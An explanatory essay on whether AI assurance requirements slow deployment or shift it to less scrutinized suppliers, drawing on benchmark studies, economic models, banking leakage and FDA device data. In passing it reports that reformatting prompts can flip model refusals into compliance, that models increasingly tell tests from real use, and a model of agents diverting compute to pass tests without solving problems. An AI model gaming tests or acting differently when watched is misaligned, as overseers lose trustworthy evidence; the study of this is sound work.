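# Does demand for AI assurance slow deployment or shift it to less scrutinized actors?

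## What is AI assurance, and how can slower deployment be told from a shift?

AI assurance is evidence that an AI system does what its supplier claims without unacceptable harm. This evidence can come from tests, audits, certification or official approval. Verification is checking a system or its output to produce that evidence. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an auditor vouches for a company's figures to people who cannot inspect the books themselves. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* applies the term to the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is.

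Companies and public bodies now use AI in medicine, lending, hiring and defence, and people disagree about how demand for assurance affects deployment in these areas. It may hold back useful systems, or shift the same uses to suppliers and channels that get little scrutiny. It may also speed up adoption, since buyers with good evidence have less reason to hesitate.

### Forms of assurance, and who asks for it

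The lightest form of assurance is testing, in which a developer runs a system against a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) or has a red team attack it to find its weak points. An audit is a formal internal or external review of how a system performs or whether the organisation behind it follows applicable rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses these terms in the same way. In certification, an independent body attests that a product or process meets a stated standard. Official approval is the strictest form, because a product can't be sold without it. For medical devices, this usually means premarket review, in which a public authority examines a product before it goes on sale.

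The reliability of assurance depends heavily on who does the checking. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), bases its model on accounting, with three roles: a responsible party, a practitioner who examines the evidence against agreed criteria, and a user who relies on the conclusion. A supplier that tests its own product fills the first two roles, and CDEI warns that suppliers may pick the checks that help their reputation. Outside assurers don't fully solve this problem. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British assurance market but calls the quality of what they sell unclear.

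Regulators are the most visible source of demand. Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those for employment or law enforcement, must complete a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) and compile extensive technical documentation before the systems enter the market. Only part of the Act applies so far. After amendments in 2026, it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

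CDEI expected that buyers in most industries would mainly want to know whether the system works. Insurers need some estimate of how often a system fails before they can price a policy. After something has gone wrong, courts decide liability, the legal duty to pay for harm that a product or decision causes. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that a supplier's statements about capability in a bid, pilot or presentation can become grounds for a claim, and calls evaluation methods the "evidential battleground".

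### Why the evidence is hard to produce

When a large neural network passes a test on one input, that doesn't guarantee that it will pass on a slightly different one, because nobody knows which features of an input determine its response. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with crash testing. Engineers understand the forces in a car crash, so a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at 60.

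They measured how much this changes safety scores. They took 160 test cases from AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, and produced each in 20 versions that differed only in formatting and in the wording of the instructions. They then gave every version to 11 language models. For most models the score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%. Changing a few characters, such as from lower to upper case, could turn a refusal into compliance. The results show that a benchmark score depends partly on how the tester phrases the questions, but they don't indicate how often the strongest systems fail, because the models tested were fairly small (7 to 70 billion parameters) and another language model graded the answers.

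*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) builds a general argument on this result, though it overstates the result as a finding about "leading" models. The European, Chinese and American frameworks for AI risk all assume that someone can assess a system before deployment and that standard benchmarks can show whether it is safe. But a benchmark is a finite set of inputs, while the conditions of real use are open-ended, and a neural network has no stable model of the world that would make its behaviour in the test a reliable guide to its behaviour outside. A pass therefore cannot certify safety, and an authority that relies on it will approve some unsafe systems. No major framework puts a number on acceptable risk either, so it is unclear what a pass ought to mean. In aviation, by contrast, a flight-control function may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

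This tells against guarantees more than against evidence. If a tester draws inputs at random from the conditions in which a system will work, the failures in the sample do put a limit, at a stated level of confidence, on the failure rate in those conditions. Levy and Perl's own proposal rests on that fact. An authority would fix a tolerable failure probability and a domain of inputs, and the developer would sample from the domain and show that an upper bound on the failure rate lies below the limit. The difficulty is the number of samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they use, a tester who wants confidence 1 − α that the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by no more than t needs

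n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

independent samples. For t = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, that is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A sharper formula, for a run without a single failure, brings it down to about 4.6 billion, and the result still covers nothing outside the chosen domain. Levy and Perl's sampling tool estimates the risk around each input from far fewer trials, by assuming that a model's confidence scores follow a normal curve. For language models given text with typing errors, the scores often do not. Levy and Perl also concede that Hoeffding's bound is conservative enough to make developers abandon models that are in fact safe.

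A certificate also goes out of date. Levy and Perl would require a new one whenever the developer materially updates the system or its conditions of use change, and AI developers update often. In a survey cited by the UK government, approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity certification, took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not take part because of the cost. At that pace, an AI certificate could describe a version that the developer has already replaced. Outside assurers may also fail to get the data and documents they need, because the firms they audit fear exposing trade secrets.

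AI models are also hard to evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. It also reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a research review, found rapidly growing doubt that benchmarks measure safety well, even though several key provisions of the EU AI Act rely on them.

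### Delay, abandonment, shift and growth

A supplier that must produce this evidence may deploy later than planned or abandon the project. The deployment may instead shift to a less scrutinized actor, meaning a supplier, user or channel that faces fewer or weaker checks for the same use. Total use may also grow because buyers gain confidence.

CDEI explains how assurance could increase adoption by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. A hospital that distrusts a reliable system loses its benefits, and good evidence of reliability would correct that mistake. The UK government bases its policy on the same reasoning, that assurance raises confidence and confidence supports adoption. This reasoning describes what evidence could do, but it isn't backed by a comparison of adoption with and without that evidence. Evidence can also show that a trusted system is unreliable, in which case deployment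 should fall.

Several of these outcomes can occur together, and the leakage rate helps to separate them. The measure comes from climate policy. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), by the United Nations' climate panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. Applied to assurance:

leakage rate = (rise in less scrutinized deployment caused by a requirement) ÷ (fall in scrutinized deployment caused by it)

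Suppose an audit rule leads suppliers to withdraw 100 systems. At a leakage rate of 0, nothing replaces them and total deployment falls by 100. At 0.3, 30 unaudited systems replace them and the total falls by 70. At 1, 100 unaudited systems replace them, so the rule changes who deploys but not the total. Above 1, total deployment is higher than it would have been without the rule, and all of the increase is in unaudited systems. The rate can also be negative, as *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* notes for emissions. That would happen here if the rule also made users wary of unaudited systems. The measure does not apply when a requirement increases scrutinized deployment, because there is no fall to divide by. The date of measurement also matters, because delayed systems look abandoned until they are deployed.

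Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely with their assumptions. Two models of the Kyoto Protocol in the IPCC's survey gave central figures of about 11%. Another, which assumed economies of scale and interchangeable products, gave 25% to 130%. According to a literature review that the IPCC cites, substantial leakage is unlikely in practice because transport costs, local market conditions and incomplete information all favour local producers. Software costs almost nothing to transport, which removes one of these advantages, although a hospital's system still has to fit local records and law.

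### Five routes of shift

A use can move to a less scrutinized actor in at least five ways:

- It can go to another firm: when the British regulator raised capital requirements for particular banks, branches of foreign banks outside its rules lent more.
- It can go to a product description that escapes review: Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems in high-risk fields, so a supplier may present its tool as mere preparation for a human decision.
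- It can go to another country: OpenAI has warned, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports, that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight.
- It can go to unapproved use inside an organisation: an employee whose company is still reviewing a chatbot does the same work through a private account.
- It can go to a buyer that waives its own checks: a ministry in a hurry buys a system under an emergency procedure that skips the usual tests.

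Changing the firm, product description or country moves a use across a regulatory boundary, which separates the firms, products or uses a rule covers from those it doesn't. Using a private account or waiving a test need not cross such a boundary, and may leave little trace in public records. Much of the material on moves to another country is prediction. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes OpenAI's premise that oversight badly slows development. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) also makes a prediction, that developers will shop among the EU's national sandboxes, where they try out systems under a regulator's supervision.

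### The missing comparison

A rise in the market share of unaudited tools doesn't by itself show that a rule shifted deployment to them. If their share grows from a fifth to a third after a rule takes effect, the tools may have become cheaper or better, and might have gained the same ground without the rule. Their share can also rise when nobody has switched to them. Suppose a market has 80 audited and 20 unaudited systems, and suppliers abandon 30 of the audited ones. The unaudited share rises from 20% to almost 29%, although there are still only 20 unaudited systems and the leakage rate is 0.

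Both parts of the leakage rate measure changes caused by the requirement, so estimating them means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The closest substitute is to compare similar suppliers, serving similar customers at the same time, for whom the requirement changed by different amounts and for reasons unrelated to demand for the product. A researcher can then see whether the affected suppliers cut back, and whether less scrutinized rivals serving the same customers as those suppliers expanded more than those serving other customers.

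Banking provides such a case. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) studied Britain from 1998 to 2007, when the regulator set a separate minimum for each bank's capital, the cushion against losses, at between 8% and 23% of its risk-weighted assets. The regulator based these minimums mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting, and much less on its current finances, so the changes came fairly close to an experiment. Banks lent less when their requirements were tightened. Branches of foreign banks, which answered to supervisors in their home countries, lent more when regulated banks active in the same sectors faced tighter requirements. For each 1% that the requirements took off regulated lending growth, a branch's lending growth rose by about 3%. The average branch lent only a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, but there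 were 173 branches and 104 regulated banks. Multiplying the branches' response by their relative size and number, 3.0 × (63/950) × (173/104), gives a leakage rate of about 0.33.

Aiyar and colleagues call this a rough estimate and probably a lower bound on total leakage, since borrowers could also turn to bonds or to lenders abroad. They could not completely rule out that something else affected both the requirements and the lending.

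AI seldom offers as good a comparison. A rule tends to apply to all suppliers in a field from the same day, and many of them adapt before then. Deployments outside the rule mostly go unrecorded, so their number is unknown. The AI Act is being introduced in stages up to 2028, which may make it possible to compare types of product, if someone counts both the deployments covered by the rules and those that are not.

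### Less scrutinized and less safe

Even a well-measured shift to less scrutinized actors does not show that anyone is worse off, because an actor can face fewer checks without its systems doing more harm. The foreign branches in Britain typically faced a capital requirement of 8%, against an average of 11% for the banks under British rules, but the leakage estimate does not measure whether their loans defaulted more often. If Stanovsky and colleagues are right that benchmark-based approval will "falsely certify unsafe systems", approval does not prove safety either.

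Sometimes weaker oversight directly affects safety. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. This is a good reason to expect more misuse, though it doesn't measure how much harm has occurred.

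A short calculation combines the two claims. Suppose a scrutinized deployment causes expected harm S, a less scrutinized one causes expected harm U, and the leakage rate is L. For every scrutinized deployment that a requirement removes, total harm changes by L × U − S. At a leakage rate of one third, harm rises only if the less scrutinized deployments are more than three times as harmful as the ones removed. At a rate of 1, harm rises if they are at all more harmful. The calculation leaves out the benefits people lose when a useful system is removed and any improvement the checks make to the systems that remain.

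## What does economic theory predict?

Economic models can predict anything from abandoned projects to a larger market, depending mainly on who pays when a system fails and how much buyers can learn about the system before buying it.

### Cheap automation, costly verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI agents take over a growing share of work. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools and taking actions, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Every task in the model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In the simplified version, the cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power, so it halves each time computing power doubles. The cost to verify follows a different formula:

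cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

Errors can show within milliseconds, as when code fails to compile, or only after years, as with an investment in a start-up. The formula for the cost of verification includes experience, which people gain by doing the work, but not computing power. In the model's steady state, the stock of experience equals the time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people gain all their experience from routine work and agents take over half of that work, experience eventually halves and, at an unchanged wage, the cost of verification doubles. That cost may therefore fall slowly, if better tools help experts to check, or it may rise.

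A firm automates a task when an agent does it for less than a human wage. It verifies the result when checking costs less than B, the most it will pay for verification. These two thresholds divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: agents work, people check | Runaway risk zone: agents work, nobody checks |
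| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone: people work, others can check | Pure tacit zone: people work, nobody can afford to check |

More computing power moves tasks from the lower row to the upper row, and a loss of experience moves them from left to right. Both add tasks to the runaway risk zone.

Some tasks avoid this squeeze because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. A firm can also have one AI system check another, so that the cost of verification also falls as computing power grows. They warn that the agent and the checker may make the same mistakes, so their model includes a penalty for correlated errors. They assume this penalty is large rather than estimating it. If AI checkers made mostly independent mistakes, firms could afford to verify much of what is now in the runaway risk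 zone.

### How a firm chooses its verification budget

The line between affordable and unaffordable verification is partly the firm's own choice, because it sets B. In the model, it picks the B that minimises

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

C(B) is the firm's total spending on verification. L is the amount of work it gives to agents, and s(B) is the share of that work it verifies, which rises with B. τ (tau) is alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. The product (1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L is the amount of work that is both misaligned and unverified. ℓ is what the firm itself loses on each unit of such work, through damages, insurance premiums, penalties or a damaged reputation.

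A slightly larger budget costs the firm C′(B), the extra spending. It also raises the verified share by s′(B), which saves the firm ℓ(1 − τ)L × s′(B) in expected payments. The firm keeps adding to the budget until the two are equal:

C′(B\*) = ℓ(1 − τ)L × s′(B\*)

The right-hand side is proportional to ℓ. As ℓ approaches zero, so does the saving from verification, while its cost stays the same, so the firm cuts its verification budget to the minimum.

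Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose B is total spending, so that C(B) = B, and s(B) = 1 − e^(−B/20), which means that each further unit of spending verifies less than the one before. With L = 1,000 and τ = 0.9, the firm's best budget is 20 × ln(5ℓ). A firm that pays for all the harm it causes (ℓ = 1) spends about 32 and verifies 80% of its agents' work. A firm that pays for half the harm (ℓ = 0.5) spends about 18 and verifies 60%, and one that pays for a fifth (ℓ = 0.2) spends nothing.

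With the same numbers, verification and expected liability together cost the fully liable firm about 52 and the firm at ℓ = 0.2 only 20, although the second firm's agents produce five times as much misaligned, unverified work. If the two compete for the same customers, the less liable firm can charge less, which could begin a shift toward it. Catalini and colleagues treat deployers as alike, so their model doesn't include this competition. It describes firms that check less of their own work, but a shift to less scrutinized actors requires firms to face different values of ℓ.

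They do identify another reason for firms to verify too little. One firm's verification produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use, so the firm pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit.

### Does the bottleneck stop deployment?

Catalini and colleagues conclude that the shortage of verification "does not stop deployment" but encourages firms to deploy without it. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that it "does not necessarily stop" unverified deployment. Neither claim follows from the budget formula, which takes the amount of deployment L as given and determines only how much of it the firm verifies.

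Suppose instead that the firm also chooses L, and that each deployment earns it v after running costs. Another deployment is worthwhile only if

v > ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s)

Suppose again that τ = 0.9, and that nobody can afford to verify the task, so s = 0. If the firm pays 1 per failure, its expected liability is 0.1 per deployment, and it will deploy almost anything useful. If it pays 500, its expected liability is 50, and it won't make a deployment that earns 40. The bottleneck therefore holds back deployment where liability is heavy but not where it is light. Premarket review removes the firm's choice, because the firm may not sell without evidence, whatever it would have spent on verification.

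The formula also leaves out revenue. In Catalini and colleagues' full profit calculation, revenue depends on both the amount of agents' work and the share that is verified. If buyers pay more for verified work, the firm has a reason to verify even when ℓ is zero, and its budget doesn't collapse. The budget therefore collapses only if buyers pay as much for unverified work as for verified work. Catalini and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that bad output can look exactly like good output until its errors show. That is plausible for a hidden software flaw that surfaces years later, but less so for a customer who buys every month and notices the mistakes.

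Their account of early adoption suggests the same conclusion. The first widely used AI products, such as chatbots and image generators, produced output that people could check in seconds. Buyers may have held back where checking was harder, which would mean that the bottleneck slowed deployment. But the tasks these products performed may also have been the easiest to automate, so the pattern does not establish that the bottleneck was the cause.

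The formula also assumes that C(B) does not grow with L, so a firm with more agents has more reason to verify. If each deployment instead adds the same checking cost, L cancels out of the equation and growth no longer encourages verification. That assumption fits better with the paper's premise that human checking does not scale. Like models of races between developers, the paper treats competition as a pressure to skip checks.

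When all firms verify more at once, prices, including wages, also change. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised goal, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Diversion leaves firms with fewer AI services, so they hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so agents that care at all about the firm's profit divert less. If every firm verifies more, wages rise and this incentive to do useful work weakens. Extra verification therefore doesn't always leave people better off. Moving some money from AI capacity to verification can make them better off, because it reduces diversion without sacrificing useful production.

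Pinter also finds that a measure in one sector can change behaviour in another. In a numerical example with two sectors, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it. A requirement that covers only medicine or only lending could likewise affect other fields, and those effects need not be harmful.

### Assurance that enlarges the market

Catalini and colleagues expect that without enough verification, the trade in agents' work will become a "lemons market". The term comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which analyzes a used-car market where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't.

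The argument is easy to apply to AI. Suppose 100 suppliers each sell one system, and half of the systems are reliable. A reliable system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply. An unreliable one is worth 20 and costs 10. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 60. At that price, suppliers of reliable systems would lose money, so they leave the market even though no rule forces them out. Buyers then expect only unreliable systems and pay no more than 20.

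Now an auditor offers, for 15, a certificate that only reliable systems can earn. Buyers will pay up to 100 for a certified system, which costs 85 to supply and certify, so the 50 reliable suppliers return. In this example, demand for assurance increases deployment without a mandate, because reliable suppliers gain by paying for the audit themselves.

The result depends on the price and accuracy of the certificate. If it costs more than 30, reliable suppliers stay out, because a reliable system is worth only 30 more than it costs to supply. If the certificate costs 15 but half of the unreliable systems also pass, certified systems are worth only about 73 on average, which is too little to keep reliable suppliers in the market. With these numbers, reliable suppliers stay only if at most about 23% of unreliable systems pass. AI tests may not be that accurate, since changing only the formatting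 changed the safety scores that Stanovsky and colleagues measured.

The effect of assurance also depends on how many systems were unreliable to begin with. If 80 of the 100 systems were reliable, buyers would pay 84 on average and reliable suppliers would stay without certificates. A compulsory audit would then reduce deployment from 100 systems to 80 and cost the remaining suppliers 1,200 in total. The audit may still be worthwhile if the 20 unreliable systems harm people other than their buyers, but reliable suppliers would have had a market without it.

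Official approval can also raise demand. Daniel Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff, in *Approval Regulation and Endogenous Consumer Confidence* (2010), argue that consumers are more willing to use products when they know a regulator has kept bad ones off the market. On this view, review can delay a product and still increase its use once it arrives. The gain in confidence has to outweigh the delay and the loss of good products that the regulator wrongly rejects or suppliers never submit.

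Consumers also need a reason to trust the regulator. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, study this with evolutionary game theory, in which people copy whichever behaviour is paying off for others like them. Users decide whether to adopt AI, developers whether to build it safely, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. If a share y of developers builds safely, and an unsafe system gives a user ε times the benefit of a safe one, adoption pays when

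y + ε(1 − y) > 0

If an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good (ε = −1), adoption is worthwhile only if more than half of developers build safely. If the unsafe system does three times as much harm, that share must exceed three quarters.

In the basic model, regulators receive money from AI adoption whether or not they enforce the rules. Enforcement is costly, so they always do better without it. Developers then cut corners and trust rarely develops, however severe the official penalties are. This changes when some users can see which regulators enforce the rules and adopt AI only under those regulators, because enforcement then brings in money. Once developers comply, regulators gain from enforcing the rules if the share of these users, multiplied by the funding that adoption brings, exceeds the cost of enforcement.

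Alalawi and colleagues did not test any of this on data, and they assume that regulators' reputations are public. But they point out that a certificate attracts buyers only if buyers can judge whoever issued it, a condition the lemons argument takes for granted.

### Firms that cannot pay damages

Liability gives firms a reason to verify their systems only if they can pay damages. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the damages a court might award, so it would not pay for part of the harm it risks causing.

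Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, and a test costing 3 would halve that chance. The test reduces expected harm from 10 to 5, so it is worth its price. A firm with assets of 100 will pay for it, because it saves 5 in expected damages. A firm with assets of 40 can't lose more than 40, so the test saves it only 2, and it won't buy it. The test is worthwhile only for firms with assets of at least 60. Doubling the damages to 200 would not change the smaller firm's decision.

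In the budget formula, a poor firm's ℓ therefore stops rising once damages exceed its assets. Stricter liability then raises costs only for firms that can pay. Business may move to firms that can't, or a large company may put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. The size of these effects has to be measured, and economists have measured some effects of liability in medical devices.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy, since an insurer has the money to pay claims and therefore a reason to demand evidence of safety. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers can reduce harm by charging risky customers more, monitoring them, or refusing to cover firms without adequate safeguards. But insurance also protects firms from the cost of carelessness, which can make them less careful, and insurers have sometimes set premiums too low to win customers or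 accepted superficial checks. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than this added carelessness causes.

Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from those that harm other people. Buyers can avoid a product they know is dangerous, so firms face market pressure as well as liability. Other people can't apply that pressure because they aren't customers. By this reasoning, the collapse in verification that Catalini and colleagues predict is most likely where the people harmed are not customers, since the firm then has little revenue to lose by not verifying.

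Trout recommends requiring the companies that train the most capable AI models to carry insurance, but only for catastrophic risks. They could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the proposal would benefit the author's industry, although the company did not fund the research.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

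A safety requirement can reduce safety even when every firm it covers complies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this for a simplified market with two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer works on safety first, and the specialist adds to it. They share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises linearly with the safety of the finished product. The cost of safety work rises with the square of the effort, so each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

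With an even split of revenue and the simplest cost figures, the game runs as follows:

1. Without a rule, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Beyond that point, extra safety would cost each of them more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.
2. A regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than it already had.
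3. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 or give up the product, so it stops spending on safety.
4. The specialist does all the work itself. This costs about 0.240, just under its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in business.
5. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005.

That loss of safety is small, but a weaker rule can cause a larger one. Solving the same equations for other minimum levels shows that any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that level, so the worst rule reduces safety by about a quarter. A requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A requirement between 0.50 and 2 raises safety, and one above 2 makes both firms abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule reduces safety in this simple game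 however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

In this case, safety work shifts from the developer, which the rule doesn't cover, to the specialist, but no deployment moves to another supplier. The finished product gets more scrutiny but is less safe, which is another reason to measure scrutiny and safety separately.

In the model, regulating both firms solves the problem. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than without any rule. Both firms would gain from agreeing to these levels voluntarily, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement unless a rule made it binding. Once the developer has invested, the specialist does best by doing less than it promised.

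Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer and several competing specialists and finds that a minimum safety level for either the developer or the specialists raises investment in safety rather than backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simple cost function and to the fact that they don't directly model competition and bargaining over fees. The timing of negotiation may also matter. Laufer and colleagues let the firms agree on shares before anyone invests, so the developer can do nothing and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and negotiates its fee afterwards, when a less safe AI model is worth less to the specialists.

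So the backfiring result is a reason for caution about rules that cover only one end of a supply chain, and it depends on how contracts work. Tsoy's model is limited to everyday errors, such as bad advice from a travel company's chatbot, not catastrophes, and it assumes that more safety work never makes an AI model less useful. Even so, Tsoy finds that strict rules reduce profits, which might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

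### When leakage cancels the gain

A rule's effect on total harm depends on how much it reduces scrutinized deployment, how much safer it makes the scrutinized deployment that remains, and how much of the lost deployment moves to less scrutinized actors. The worked example below combines these three factors. From here on, L again stands for the leakage rate.

Scrutinized firms make 100 deployments that cause harm of 1 each. Other firms make 20 that cause harm of 3 each. Total harm is 100 + 60 = 160. A new assurance rule then cuts the scrutinized deployments to 60 and, through better checks, reduces their harm to 0.6 each. Of the 40 that disappear, 40L reappear with less scrutinized firms. Total harm becomes

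60 × 0.6 + (20 + 40L) × 3 = 96 + 120L

This is below 160 only if L is less than 64/120, or about 53%. At a leakage rate of one third, roughly what the study of British banks implied, harm falls to 136. If all 40 deployments reappear, it rises to 216.

Of the 64 units of harm that the rule removes before leakage, 40 come from lost deployments and 24 from improvements in the remaining 60 deployments. If the rule drove firms away without making the remaining deployments safer, the break-even leakage rate would be 33%. A requirement that improves products can therefore reduce total harm at a higher leakage rate than one that produces only paperwork.

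The result is just as sensitive to how harmful the less scrutinized deployments are. If each causes harm h, the break-even leakage rate is 1.6/h:

| Harm per less scrutinized deployment | Leakage rate above which the rule raises total harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160% |
| 1.6 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 16% |

In the top row, less scrutinized deployments are no worse than the scrutinized ones were before the rule, so the rule reduces harm even if every lost deployment reappears. In the bottom row, a leakage rate of one fifth is enough to make the rule counterproductive. The average harm among less scrutinized firms may misstate the harm from deployments that move, because these may differ from the ones already there. Suppliers with the riskiest products have the most to fear from an audit, so they may be the first to leave.

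So far the example has counted only harm, as if nobody missed the deployments that vanish. Let each deployment bring its users a benefit of b, before any harm, whoever supplies it. The rule eliminates 40(1 − L) deployments altogether, so its net effect is

64 − 120L − 40b(1 − L)

With b = 1, the rule does more good than harm only if leakage stays below 30%, instead of 53%. With b = 1.6, the rule breaks even at zero leakage, and any leakage makes it a net loss. With b above 3, even a less scrutinized deployment brings more benefit than harm, so leakage reduces the rule's net loss. An example could be a useful medical tool that patients can get only through an unapproved channel.

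The assurance itself also costs money. With b = 1 and a leakage rate of 20%, the rule's net gain before audit costs is 8, or about 0.13 for each of the 60 remaining deployments. If an audit costs more than that per deployment, the rule produces a net loss.

All these figures are based on the assumption that scrutinized deployment shrinks. It might grow if buyers were staying away because they couldn't tell good systems from bad. Suppose the same rule raises scrutinized deployments from 100 to 120 and lowers the harm from each one from 1 to 0.6. Suppose it also attracts enough customers away from less scrutinized firms to cut their deployments from 20 to 10, with harm still at 3 each. Total deployment then rises from 120 to 130, and total harm falls from 160 to 102.

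## Did official review of medical devices slow innovation or move it?

Medical devices provide real measurements to compare with these invented numbers. American regulators have eased the review of some types of device while keeping it the same for similar types. Europe and the United States long applied different rules to the same products, and Europe tightened its rules in 2021.

### The three device classes

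The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts device types into three classes by risk. The class largely determines what a manufacturer must do before it may sell, as Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, explains:

| Class | Usual requirement before sale | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|
| I: low risk, such as tongue depressors | Register the facility; about 90% of types need no further submission | 41% |
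| II: moderate risk, such as spinal fusion devices | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the 510(k) route) | 56% |
| III: high risk or too little known, such as coronary stents | Obtain premarket approval, supported by clinical evidence | 2% |

The 510(k) route is cheaper because the manufacturer compares its device with an older one and seldom needs clinical trials. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, judged that this comparison was not enough to assure safety.

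Rogers takes cost figures from a 2010 survey of 204 companies by Josh Makower and colleagues. The companies estimated that, on average, dealing with the FDA cost $24 million and added ten months of delay for a Class II device. For a Class III device, they estimated that it cost $75 million of the $94 million spent from concept to approval. Companies have a reason to overstate the cost of review because they pay for it. Most of those surveyed were at an early stage, so the averages may not apply to established manufacturers that know the procedure. The companies would also have spent some of the money on testing even without a regulator, to persuade hospitals or prepare for lawsuits.

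### The cost of going first

Review can also affect which firms innovate. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer, or 7.2 months, in FDA review than the devices that followed it. This implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total spent bringing a new high-risk device to market, or almost $7 million at the survey's figure of $94 million.

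Approval times became shorter once the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. They had little to do with how novel the technology was, which suggests that reviewers' need for time to understand it was not the main cause of delay. Much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what an application must contain, which Stern distinguishes from uncertainty about how a product works. A regulator can reduce uncertainty about applications by saying in advance what evidence it wants, without accepting weaker evidence.

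Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. This is consistent with delay hurting firms with little money most, although small firms may hold back for other reasons. A firm that waits for a rival to go first still goes through the FDA, so the delay changes who pioneers a device without shifting the work to a less scrutinized actor.

### What happened when the FDA eased review

Rogers collected the FDA's reclassifications of device types from 1980 to 2015. In 12 cases, including daily-wear soft contact lenses and digital mammography, the FDA moved a type from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. In 1996 and 1998 it moved about 120 types, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I.

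Rogers compared these with three groups of device types whose class did not change at the time. The first, which Rogers preferred, had similar earlier figures for patents and other outcomes. The second treated similar conditions and included types such as extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in Class III. The third contained types that the FDA reclassified only later. The affected and unaffected types had followed similar trends before the changes, and manufacturers could hardly predict the timing, since the FDA took about a decade to decide on contact lenses. Rogers left out moves from Class III to II that manufacturers had petitioned for, because patenting jumped in the year the FDA announced them, which suggests that firms had petitioned when they had something ready to patent.

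The table gives the estimates from the preferred comparison, per device type and year:

| Outcome | Average before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | |
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 (about 140%) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 (about 315%) |
| Firms submitting a device for the first time | 0.07 | +0.42 (600%) |
| **Class II to I** | | |
| Patents | 16.5 | +10.4 (about 63%, not statistically significant) |
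| New firms filing patents | 7.5 | +5.4 (72%) |

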